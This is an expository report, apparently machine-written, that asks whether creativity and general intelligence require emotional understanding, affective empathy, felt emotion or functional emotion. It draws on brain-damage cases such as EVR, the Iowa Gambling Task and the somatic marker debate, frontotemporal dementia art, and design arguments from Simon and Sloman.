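# Is Emotional Understanding Necessary for Creativity and General Intelligence?

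## What does it mean to say that intelligence or creativity needs emotional understanding?

Psychologists, philosophers of mind and, more recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether creativity and general intelligence depend on emotional understanding. Some people hold that a mind without empathy, or without any grasp of feelings, could not be fully creative, wise or generally intelligent. Others answer that emotion is only one way of doing certain jobs, such as deciding what deserves attention, and that a mind could do them by other means. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the words, since "emotional understanding" can mean several capacities and "necessary" has more than one sense.

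Suppose an adviser, either a person or a machine, can always predict which employees will take a planned merger as an insult and which will hide their alarm behind jokes, but shares none of these feelings. Nobody has found so pure a case, but *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) describes a patient, S.M., who comes close in the case of fear. She had complete damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a small, deep structure. She handled snakes and spiders, and she did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. She also seemed not to feel fear, in experiments or in ordinary life. Yet she could describe perfectly well what causes fear and how frightened people behave. In this respect, Adolphs writes, she had "just what a large language model would also have". Large language models are the AI systems that learn from text and power chatbots.

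### Understanding, sharing and feeling

The adviser has emotional understanding, the ability to recognise, explain and predict one's own and other people's emotions, whether or not one feels anything in response. Developmental psychologists use nearly the same definition. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* defines it as the way a child "identifies, predicts, and explains emotion in him/herself and others". Psychologists can test this skill because some answers are better than others. Floman, Brackett and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of an Ability Measure of Emotion Understanding*, built a test of whether people know the themes behind 19 emotions, such as perceived injustice behind anger or the loss of something valued behind sadness. They took the correct answers from theory and earlier research, and gave partial credit for near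 misses. Because the test measures knowledge of emotions, someone could get full marks without feeling any.

Understanding other people's emotions is called cognitive empathy. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* gives the example of someone who sees a stranger crying and infers that the stranger is sad, without caring or feeling sad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* questions the name, because most people associate empathy with knowing somehow "from the inside" how another person feels, while cognitive empathy would also include inferring this from a medical diagnosis alone.

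Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's emotion, such as distress at their distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several states that fall under or near this wide definition. Emotional contagion is catching a feeling without noticing its source, as when a person picks up a crowd's panic. Personal distress is feeling bad in response to someone else's trouble without feeling bad for them. Sympathy is sorrow or concern for someone in need. It does not require a matching emotion, and a detached recognition that someone is suffering might be enough to cause it. The adviser who shares nobody's feelings could therefore still be concerned for other people, so an argument that good judgement requires concern is not enough to establish that it requires shared feelings.

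The example also leaves open what emotions the adviser feels. Someone can be unmoved by colleagues but terrified of flying. Felt emotion is the conscious experience of emotion, of any kind and about anything. Functional emotion is an internal state that has some of the effects of an emotion, such as steering attention or choice, whether or not its owner feels anything. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) argue for studying emotions in this functional sense. They imagine alien scientists who land on Earth with no concept of consciousness. The aliens could explain reflexes without supposing any mental states, but to explain complex behaviour they would have to posit internal states, and one class of these would roughly match what people call emotions. Adolphs and Andler leave feelings out for methodological reasons, but they think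 feelings are probably important too.

Adolphs gives a provisional list of the features that make a state an emotion in this sense. An emotion takes priority over other behaviour and pushes towards approach or withdrawal. It comes in degrees and lasts for a while. Many different things can trigger it, and it can lead to many different actions. For example, a tiger or just the thought of one can cause fear, and fear can lead to hiding or fleeing, whereas the knee-jerk reflex has one kind of trigger and produces one movement.

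AI researchers use the term somewhat differently. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses "functional emotions" to mean behaviour like that of a person influenced by an emotion, when the model's internal representations of emotion concepts produce it. The researchers say that such states may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply subjective experience. They also found no evidence that persistent neural activity holds an emotional state, though the model can keep track of emotions by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation. Persistence is one of the features on Adolphs's list, so it is debatable how well these states qualify.

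Emotional intelligence combines skill at perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed it in 1990 as a mental ability, and *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* describes the test that grew out of their work, with separate tasks for each of the four skills. Other researchers treat emotional intelligence as a personality trait, which *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence and Its Relationships* describes as including people's perceptions of their own emotional dispositions. Self-ratings are weaker evidence of skill than test results, since people who read others badly may not know it. But even the ability version is ambiguous about whether emotional intelligence requires having feelings. Salovey and Mayer's later definition, which *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from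 the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* quotes, includes the ability to "access and/or generate feelings when they facilitate thought". A being without feelings fails that requirement by definition. In the test, however, people judge which moods would help with which kinds of thinking, and such a being could answer from knowledge alone.

### Creativity, intelligence and wisdom

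The standard definition of creativity, which *The Manic Idea Creator?* credits to Runco and Jaeger, requires originality and effectiveness. A convincing forgery of the Mona Lisa may take talent, as *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* notes, but it is not original. Nonsense can be original without being effective. One stricter definition, reported in *The Language of Creativity*, replaces usefulness with "meaning to other people". Neither definition mentions what the creator feels, but both involve an audience, so emotional understanding could matter in practice. A novelist who cannot guess what readers will find moving has a handicap that a mathematician may not have.

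*Intelligence and Creativity* objects that the standard definition captures only recognised achievement. Researchers therefore separate creative potential from creative achievement. They often measure potential by divergent thinking, the production of many varied ideas from one prompt, such as unusual uses for a brick. They measure achievement by adding up what a person has done in the arts and sciences. Achievement also reflects motivation, persistence and opportunity, according to *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, and the two measures usually correlate only modestly. Emotion that keeps a painter at work for twenty years might matter a great deal for achievement but hardly at all for having ideas.

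General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, gives it a narrower meaning. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, *g*, summarises that tendency statistically. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. Because *g* describes differences within a population, it is hard to apply to a single machine. People who ask whether an AI system is generally intelligent usually have breadth across tasks in mind, which formal definitions of artificial general intelligence try to make exact. If those tasks include calming a frightened child or negotiating a truce, an agent that cannot predict emotions will do badly at them, though this doesn't imply that the agent has to feel anything.

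Wisdom, roughly good judgement about the hard questions of life, is a third target of the claim.

### How strong is "necessary"?

*The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) defines a necessary condition for something as one whose absence guarantees that the thing is absent too. Air is necessary for human life, although people need other things as well. A sufficient condition guarantees the result but may have substitutes. In Swartz's example, a scheduled flight will get a traveller from Calgary to Vancouver, but so will a car or a horse. People who call emotion one of several ways to do a job are saying that, like the flight, it is sufficient but not necessary.

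The claim that intelligence or creativity needs emotion comes in three strengths:

- **Necessary by definition.** The requirement is part of what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of Cockneys, who by the traditional definition are those born within the sound of Bow Bells. No survey of Londoners could overturn that.
- **Necessary for humans.** Human brains work in such a way that a person without the capacity could not do the thing, whatever other creatures can manage.
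- **Necessary for any mind.** No possible design, biological or artificial, could do without it.

A requirement that holds by definition holds for any mind, and one that holds for any mind holds for humans. A single person who was truly both creative and without emotional understanding would therefore refute all three versions. If a machine met the same conditions, it would refute the claim about any mind but not the claim about humans. Defenders of a definition can always reply that the machine is not *really* creative, but then the argument is about a word, and they need a reason for the definition other than excluding the machine.

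Research on facial expressions offers an example of how a claim about humans can be refuted. Many researchers have held that people cannot recognise facial expressions quickly and accurately unless they covertly imitate them. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) gave five difficult tests of expression recognition to 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a condition that paralyses the face from birth. The standard for passing was strict. Participants had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the average of healthy, highly educated young adults on every test. Two people passed, which nobody with a paralysed face should have done if imitation were necessary. Vannuscorps and colleagues then checked whether this result was misleading. The two were no worse at recognising expressions than at recognising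 faces or emotional voices, they made much the same mistakes as the comparison group, and they could move their faces only slightly.

The other nine did not meet the standard, but this doesn't show that imitation is necessary, since Moebius syndrome often affects vision and other abilities as well. Imitation may still help. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* reports a mild deficit in emotion recognition among 13 children with the syndrome. But imitation could help without being necessary. Vannuscorps and colleagues observe that seeing a speaker's lips changes what listeners hear, and no one has concluded from this that hearing speech requires sight.

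The strength of a counterexample also depends on how much emotion the person lacks. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* reports that only S.M.'s experience of fear appeared impaired and that she had other emotions. In a later study, three people with amygdala damage on both sides had panic attacks when they inhaled carbon dioxide, so people with this damage can still feel some fear. S.M.'s understanding of fear was also incomplete. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could not identify fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face. Her case is evidence against the idea that a person needs normal fear to know what fear is. It provides little evidence about whether a person needs *some* emotion to think well, though people arguing about emotion and intelligence often confuse the two claims.

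The same review reports that people whose amygdala damage came later in life recognise fearful faces normally, which led researchers to suggest that the amygdala is necessary for acquiring this knowledge but not for using it. An emotional capacity could likewise be necessary only while someone is learning something. Language models raise a similar problem, because they learned about fear from the writing of people who had felt it.

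Crossing the capacities with creativity, general intelligence and wisdom gives twelve separate claims. Each cell describes a case that would refute one of them.

| Supposed requirement | Creativity | General intelligence | Wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional understanding | An original artist or inventor who cannot tell what people feel | A solver of many kinds of problem who cannot tell what people feel | A sound judge of hard questions who cannot tell what people feel |
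| Affective empathy | A fine novelist whom nobody's distress affects | A person with high scores on varied mental tests whom nobody's distress affects | A good counsellor whom nobody's distress affects |
| Felt emotion | A maker of new and valuable work who has no emotional experience | A quick learner of almost any task who has no emotional experience | A giver of wise advice who has no emotional experience |
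| Functional emotion | The same work, with no internal state doing an emotion's job | The same learning, with no such state | The same advice, with no such state |

The row for felt emotion is the hardest to fill with confidence because, as Adolphs says, researchers have no clear criteria for telling whether even an animal has conscious experiences. Functional emotion is hard to separate from simpler control states. Adolphs expects that line to be partly a matter of convention, and anyone who counts enough of the simpler states as emotions will find functional emotion in every capable agent.

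### Reading correlations and group differences

Most of the evidence about people comes as a correlation or a difference between groups. The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. Its square is the share of variance the two scores have in common, so *r* = 0.2 means about 4 percent. Such a link is real but nearly useless for predicting what one person will do. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) pooled 30 studies and found *r* = 0.16 between intelligence scores and creative achievement, which is under 3 percent of shared variance. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 112 studies and found a somewhat higher correlation, *r* = 0.25, between intelligence and divergent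 thinking.

Researchers often report differences between groups as Hedges' *g*, which is different from the *g* that stands for the general factor of intelligence. It is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) had 9,358 students in Hong Kong list uses for common objects. The students listed about 11.6 uses on average, and the girls listed about one and a half more than the boys, which converts to a Hedges' *g* of about 0.2. With a gap of that size and bell-shaped scores, about 58 percent of the higher group would score above the lower group's average.

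Neither number can show that something is necessary, and a small one cannot rule it out. The psychologist J. P. Guilford thought that a high IQ was "almost a necessary condition" for divergent thinking, though not a sufficient one. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* explains that, if he was right, a plot of the scores should fill a triangle: less intelligent people would all have low creativity scores, and highly intelligent people could have any score. The correlation between scores in such a plot can be quite modest.

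Some researchers therefore look directly for the empty corner, where people low on the supposed requirement and high on the outcome would be. Mercier and Lubart did this with 1,384 workers in France and concluded that traits such as confidence in one's own creativity appeared necessary for creativity at work. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace*, then generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same sample size and correlations but no necessary conditions built in. Every effect Mercier and Lubart had reported was smaller than expected from the artificial data. The usual test checks only whether the empty corner is larger than zero, which Sorjonen and colleagues liken to testing a strength drug by checking whether the people who take it can lift more than zero kilos. They think that proving necessity from observations is almost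 impossible in most situations, because it would require observing every case.

Ordinary people vary in empathy, but hardly any have no emotion at all, so a correlation between empathy and intelligence or creativity among them is almost no evidence of what a mind without emotion would be like. Even a perfect correlation in every human population would leave open whether a mind with a different design could be as intelligent or creative without emotion.

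## What happens to judgement and creativity when brain damage dulls emotion?

People whose emotions were dulled by brain damage provide more direct evidence. The best known is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio recalls that patients like Elliot led him to reject the advice he grew up with, that good decisions need a cool head. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) makes clear that Elliot is also EVR, the patient in a 1985 case study by Eslinger and Damasio, so the two accounts count as evidence from a single case.

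EVR was an accountant and community leader with a happy marriage and two children. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he then divorced twice in two years, failed at a series of jobs, and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

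His test results did not reveal this. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* gives his IQ as over 130 and reports high scores on tests of executive function, the planning and control of one's thinking. According to Dunn and colleagues, his attention, working memory, mental flexibility and social knowledge were also normal.

His emotional life had changed along with his decisions. Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* reports that the harm he was doing to himself did not seem to bother him. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes an experiment on people with the same kind of damage. Participants looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies, while researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal. Healthy people and people with damage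 elsewhere in the brain reacted to the disturbing pictures, but the patients with ventromedial damage did not.

EVR's case is strong evidence that an adult can keep a high IQ after losing normal emotional reactions. It is also evidence that emotional understanding isn't enough for good judgement. In a laboratory, he could still draw on his knowledge of social situations, which overlaps a great deal with emotional understanding, though the two aren't quite the same. If he chose a bad business partner, it was probably not because he had lost that knowledge.

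### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio reasoned that the loss of emotion had caused the bad decisions. His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose that a woman once lost her savings to a charming business partner, and that another charming man now offers her a deal. The hypothesis explains her reaction in four steps:

1. **Learning.** The original loss upset her, and the upset included changes in her heart, gut and muscles. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state.
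2. **Reactivation.** The new offer brings back the facts of the old one, and the stored link brings back the bodily state. Either her body really changes, which Damasio calls the "body loop", or her brain adopts the pattern of activity that such a change would have produced, which he calls the "as if" loop.
3. **Marking.** The state occurs together with the thought of signing the contract, and marks that option as bad. She may notice a gut feeling, or the marker may bias her thinking without her noticing anything. It may also help to keep the danger in her attention and working memory.
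4. **Narrowing.** She drops some options at once, which leaves few enough for her to compare costs and benefits.

Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and a person has to reason through each one and its possible outcomes. This is slow, and it may leave out the lessons of experience. Damasio describes random or impulsive choice as a related pattern. The two hours EVR spent choosing a restaurant fit the slow pattern, and his business venture fits the impulsive one.

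In this report's terms, Damasio claims that good human decisions under uncertainty depend on a functional emotion, which the person sometimes also feels. This is a weaker claim than "reason needs emotion". Somatic markers assist logical analysis but do not replace it, and they can be unconscious. Damasio thinks many everyday decisions involve no feeling at all.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Because patients like EVR passed the standard tests, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa needed a test that such patients would fail. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks of cards, and try to win as much as they can. They may switch decks whenever they like. Every card pays something, but some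 also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but players aren't told this in advance.

*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs card by card. Over the first ten cards of each deck they come to this:

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
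| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250, an average loss of $25 per card. Ten cards from deck C bring in $500 and cost $250, an average gain of $25 per card. Decks A and B are therefore bad in the long run and decks C and D are good, whether the penalties are frequent and small or rare and large. Someone who took 80 cards from the bad decks would lose the whole loan.

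In the 1994 study, 44 healthy people tried all the decks and gradually moved to the good ones, settling on them about halfway through. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing mostly from the bad decks, lost the loan and had to borrow more. EVR played several times without improving, whereas healthy people improved with practice.

In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), Bechara, Tranel and colleagues measured skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people during the card game. Both groups reacted after winning or losing money. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before they took a card, and more strongly before choosing from a bad deck. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses, which Bechara and colleagues took to be a sign of somatic markers.

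In a third study, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) regularly stopped the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what was going on in it. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and a clear idea by around the 80th. Before they reported even a hunch, they had already begun to avoid the bad decks and to sweat when about to choose from them. Three of the healthy players chose well without ever working the game out, while half of the patients worked it out and still chose badly.

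These results seemed to show that a bodily signal guides people before they know what they are doing, and that knowledge without the signal is not enough for good judgement. The evidence for the first claim has held up poorly. The second is more interesting for the question of intelligence, and researchers still disagree about how to explain it.

### What did the players know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions were too vague. A person with a tentative idea about deck B may not mention it when asked, "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." They had 20 students play with the original questions and 20 with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its gains, its losses and how often the losses came. The two groups played about equally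 well, so the detailed questionnaire had not taught students the game.

Each time the researchers asked, most of the students with the detailed questionnaire could identify a deck that had served them best so far. They knew which decks were good more reliably than they chose them. Apart from one student who seemed to be playing at random, all but one of those who were choosing well could give figures that justified the choice, and the exception could give a sensible reason in words. Maia and McClelland (2005) later calculated that, by the 50th card, at least 80 percent of the players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa group had placed the *start* of the hunch period at about the same point.

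So the anticipatory sweating could result from what players already know, rather than guide them before they know it. Maia and McClelland did not prove this, because they did not measure skin conductance, and they accept that unconscious biases might still contribute. But other experiments also support the idea. In one that Dunn and colleagues describe, healthy people had to remember a string of digits while playing a harder version of the game. They made worse choices and their anticipatory responses were impaired, which suggests that the responses depend partly on deliberate thought.

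The meaning of the sweating is also unclear. In the original game, the bad decks have bigger wins and losses as well as worse overall results. Tomb and colleagues, whose experiment Dunn and colleagues also review, changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses. People still preferred the good decks, but now sweated more before choosing from them. The Iowa group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That may be right, but players can't tell which deck to avoid from a signal alone if it rises before both good and bad choices.

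In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005), the Iowa group replied that the hypothesis had never required players to be unaware of which decks were bad. Its central claim is that emotional signals help thinking, whatever the person knows. Dunn and colleagues call this something of a retreat, since the laboratory's earlier papers had put much more emphasis on unconscious signals. Still, the most striking result, which the reply highlights and Maia and McClelland's experiment did not address, is that several patients kept choosing decks they knew were bad.

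### Why did patients choose decks that they knew were bad?

One answer involves the order of the cards. Deck B pays $100 per card until its first penalty, a loss of $1,250 near the end of the first ten cards, so the bad decks are the best ones early in the game. To do well, a player has to form a preference for them and then give it up, a skill known as reversal learning.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this idea by shuffling the decks so that the bad ones no longer looked good at the start, but otherwise kept the payoffs the same. Overall, patients with ventromedial damage played the shuffled game as well as healthy people. This is hard to reconcile with the somatic marker hypothesis, because patients without markers should fail this version too.

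Other work supports the same explanation. In an earlier study by Fellows and Farah, patients with ventromedial damage learned a simple rule normally but had trouble when it was reversed, and those with more trouble also coped worse in daily life. Rolls and colleagues found in 1994 that patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed while they went on following the old one. EVR's failure to act on what he knew might then be a failure to drop old responses.

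Bechara and colleagues, the Iowa group, answer that the brain needs an emotional "stop" signal to abandon a habit, so a failure of reversal learning is itself a failure of somatic markers. They add that their patients did move away from a bad deck after a loss, but came back sooner and more often than healthy players did. Maia and McClelland reply that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, and that damage to the connected part of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. The stop signal therefore need not pass through the body or the brain's representation of the body.

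By this point the argument is partly about what to call an emotion. If any signal that lowers the value of an option counts as a somatic marker, then reversal learning does need markers, but so does a chess program that stops considering a losing move. If a marker has to involve the body or a representation of it, the hypothesis is distinctive, but the results with shuffled decks are evidence against it. The Iowa group needs the broad meaning to answer its critics, even though the hypothesis is interesting only under the narrow one.

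### Does the signal have to come from the body?

If bodily reactions guide decisions, people whose brains receive less information from their bodies should make worse decisions. Dunn and colleagues reviewed studies that tested this. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nervous system from producing changes such as sweating and a racing heart, did better on the gambling task than healthy people. Patients whose spinal cords had been cut at the neck were not impaired. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which weakens the signals that nerves send to the brain, were mildly impaired, but this result had appeared only in conference abstracts.

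Supporters of the hypothesis can explain away the failures by arguing that signals may still reach the brain through hormones or the facial muscles, or that the brain may use the "as if" loop, which bypasses the body. Dunn and colleagues object that no experiment could block all these routes at once, which makes the theory very hard to disprove. The patients do show that a person can play the game well without several of the main channels between body and brain.

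Emotion and good play are only loosely linked in healthy people too. About 20 percent of normal adults choose mostly from the bad decks, though presumably few of them live as EVR did. When Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players of a modified version, only the good players sweated more before choosing from the bad decks, but the moderate players also learned the game. One patient with frontal damage, RMB, failed the task despite normal emotional reactions to pictures, whereas EVR had lost both those reactions and the ability to play well.

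Dunn and colleagues found reasonable evidence that the brain regions in Damasio's theory take part in such decisions, but much less evidence that bodily signals guide them. Later research has not settled the matter. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a recent review, still presents the somatic marker account alongside a cognitive one. Another recent study, *Bittersweet memories and somatic marker hypothesis*, reports that people make better long-term choices in the game when they have good control over their emotional recall. This finding concerns how emotion can help, and leaves open whether anyone could make good choices without it.

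Dulled emotion can also be an advantage. Many people turn down gambles that would pay off on average, because a loss hurts. Shiv (2005) therefore predicted that patients with weakened emotional reactions would do better than healthy people when the odds were in their favour. The Iowa group itself accepts that such patients make better decisions than normal people in certain tasks. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* compared 17 patients with medial prefrontal damage to 33 healthy people and concluded that the patients were less biased and more rational in their decisions. Only one of the patients, MJ, had ventromedial damage on both sides. He had developed personality disturbances after his injury, so better choices in an experiment can coexist with serious problems outside it.

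### New art in frontotemporal dementia

EVR's case is quite relevant to judgement but has almost nothing to do with creativity. The best evidence on creativity comes from frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes. The behavioural form markedly changes people's personalities. *Divergent Thinking Abilities in Frontotemporal Dementia* lists apathy, disinhibition, a lack of empathy and repetitive behaviour among the symptoms, while memory and visual and spatial skills remain relatively intact in the early stages.

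Some people with frontotemporal dementia start to make art. In 1998 the neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues drew attention to patients whose artistic talent seemed to emerge with the disease, and researchers have since studied such patients systematically. In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) examined how often new visual art appears, when it begins and which brain network it involves. According to *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease*, people who had shown little or no interest in the arts can become absorbed in painting, sculpture, music or poetry, and may stand at an easel for hours.

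These patients usually do badly on tests of creative thinking, which is evidence against the idea that empathy had been holding their creativity back. *Creativity in frontotemporal dementia* (Souza, Volle and colleagues, 2009) compared 17 patients with 17 matched controls to test whether degeneration of the frontal lobes increases creativity or impairs it. A later review by some of the same people, *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* (de Souza, Guimarães and colleagues, 2014), reports that frontal damage goes with impairment on various creativity tasks, whether the cause is a degenerative disease or a localized injury. The review treats the new artists as a surprising exception.

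Creative achievement can increase without an increase in creative potential. A patient who paints for eight hours a day will finish more pictures, and will probably get better at painting, without having more or better ideas. The disease may supply the drive to paint. It may also free the abilities that survive. *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* describes a theory that visual areas at the back of the right hemisphere become more active when the frontal lobes stop restraining them. Loss of empathy plays no part in either explanation. Empathy and frontal control fade together because the disease attacks neighbouring regions, so separating their effects would require patients who had lost only one of them.

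It is less clear whether the art is original. *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* describes images that can be vivid and delicately detailed, but also emotionally flat work that patients repeat compulsively. In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, Didic gives a warmer picture, drawing on the testimony of a patient's wife, for whom her husband's art became a way of communicating with him. Didic argues against a sharp line between disease and creativity.

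The same patient's art could be both compulsive and original, because "compulsive" describes only why someone paints. Plenty of healthy artists have worked obsessively, and repetition is a fault only if the later pictures add nothing to the earlier ones. In a fair test, judges would compare the patients' pictures with those of healthy beginners who had practised for as many hours, without knowing who painted which. A wife's testimony is good evidence that the art meant something to her, but weak evidence of how original it is.

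If some of these pictures are original and good, a person can make creative work after losing much of their empathy. But these patients had decades of ordinary emotional life before they fell ill, so their pictures are not evidence that someone who never had empathy could become an artist.

### From damaged brains to other minds

Cases like EVR's appear in arguments about machines, including one by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, but these patients had not lost all emotion. Damasio's patients reacted normally to sudden loud noises, and in the gambling task they sweated when they lost money. They did not react to disturbing pictures or to losses that had not happened yet. Because EVR's emotions were blunted rather than absent, neither his high IQ nor his bad decisions can show how a person with no emotion would think. A person who has lost some emotional reactions may do worse than one who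 has lost them all, if every immediate reward still attracts them but the prospect of later losses no longer holds them back.

*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes a man, R, who lost much of the insula, amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. All three regions belong to the network in Damasio's theory. R's intelligence remained within the normal range, but he also had profound amnesia, so his life after the illness isn't a clean test of what emotion contributes to judgement.

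A brain injury can also damage several psychological functions at once. EVR's surgery may have impaired his emotions and his reversal learning separately, in which case his dulled emotions accompanied his troubles but did not cause them. Similar injuries can also have very different results. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* compares a patient with Gage, the American railway foreman whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his frontal lobes in 1848. E.L.'s injury looked very similar, but he showed no such emotional or behavioural change. His damage was on one side only, and more demanding tests revealed difficulties that the standard ones had missed. Even so, a theory of the frontal lobes based on E.L. might have differed from one based on Gage.

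The age at which the damage occurs matters as well. EVR had 35 years to learn about people before his operation, which may be why his social knowledge survived. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied people whose prefrontal damage occurred before the age of 16 months. One boy had only mild difficulties in his first years at school, but by nine he lacked motivation and had little to do with other people. Early damage can thus disrupt social development, though it is hard to tell how much of this comes from missing emotion rather than other effects of the injury.

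Studying better patients would not remove these problems, because the largest one has to do with design. Human brains evolved with emotion as part of how they make decisions. Removing a part from a working system shows what that system relied on, but other systems may not need the part. For example, cutting the fuel line stops a petrol car, but an electric car doesn't have one. EVR's case is evidence that humans need emotion, at least to run an ordinary life, though reversal learning offers a competing explanation even there. His case is very weak evidence that every possible mind needs emotion.

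His case does, however, illustrate a problem for any agent with many options, uncertain outcomes and limited time. Such an agent needs a way to discard most options before thinking them through. In Damasio's theory, the human brain does this with markers that come from emotion. An agent that never had emotions would need another method, and no study of injured people can rule out that it could have one.

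## Would any intelligent agent need something that does the work of emotion?

Other researchers start from design instead of injury. They ask what problems any agent with many goals, little time and incomplete information would face, and argue that whatever solved those problems would amount to emotion. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the real question was "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2017), in *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*, consider that question still open. People who think machines need emotions to be intelligent disagree about what job emotion does.

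### Dropping one task for another

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs, unlike people, did not think in close connection with emotion or have many motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon tried to show how a theory of the mind as an information processor could include both emotion and multiple motives.

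Simon assumes that a mind can do only a few things at a time. Such a mind can still handle many goals without any special machinery for emotion. It can queue them, or look for actions that satisfy several criteria at once, as when a gentleman wants dinner but also wants to eat it in a dinner jacket. It can stop working on a goal when the result is good enough or too much time has passed.

Deadlines are harder to handle with a queue of goals. If the kitchen catches fire while someone is writing a letter, escaping can't wait until the letter is finished. Simon argues that the mind therefore needs an interrupt system, which monitors for urgent conditions while other work continues and can stop the current activity to start another. The trigger may be a loud noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a memory that causes anxiety. Simon identifies this system with emotion because sudden, intense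 events interrupt people, arouse their bodies and usually make them feel something. He largely sets the feelings aside and assumes that they result from the bodily arousal.

An agent that could never interrupt what it was doing would not survive long in a dangerous world, so the argument for interrupts is sound, but it is less clear that interrupts are emotions. One of Simon's own examples is EPAM, an early program that simulated people memorising lists of syllables. EPAM could interrupt its learning when a new syllable appeared, and hardly anyone would call that an emotion. Simon also says that his subject is human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers.

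In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) developed a similar idea, that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, it can disturb the processes that serve the others. Many readers took the paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) calls this a misreading by "wishful thinkers". The original claim was that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment would need mechanisms such as fast "alarms", and that these would make emotional states possible. Sloman (1990) had already written in *Emotions* that the mechanisms generate emotional states "incidentally".

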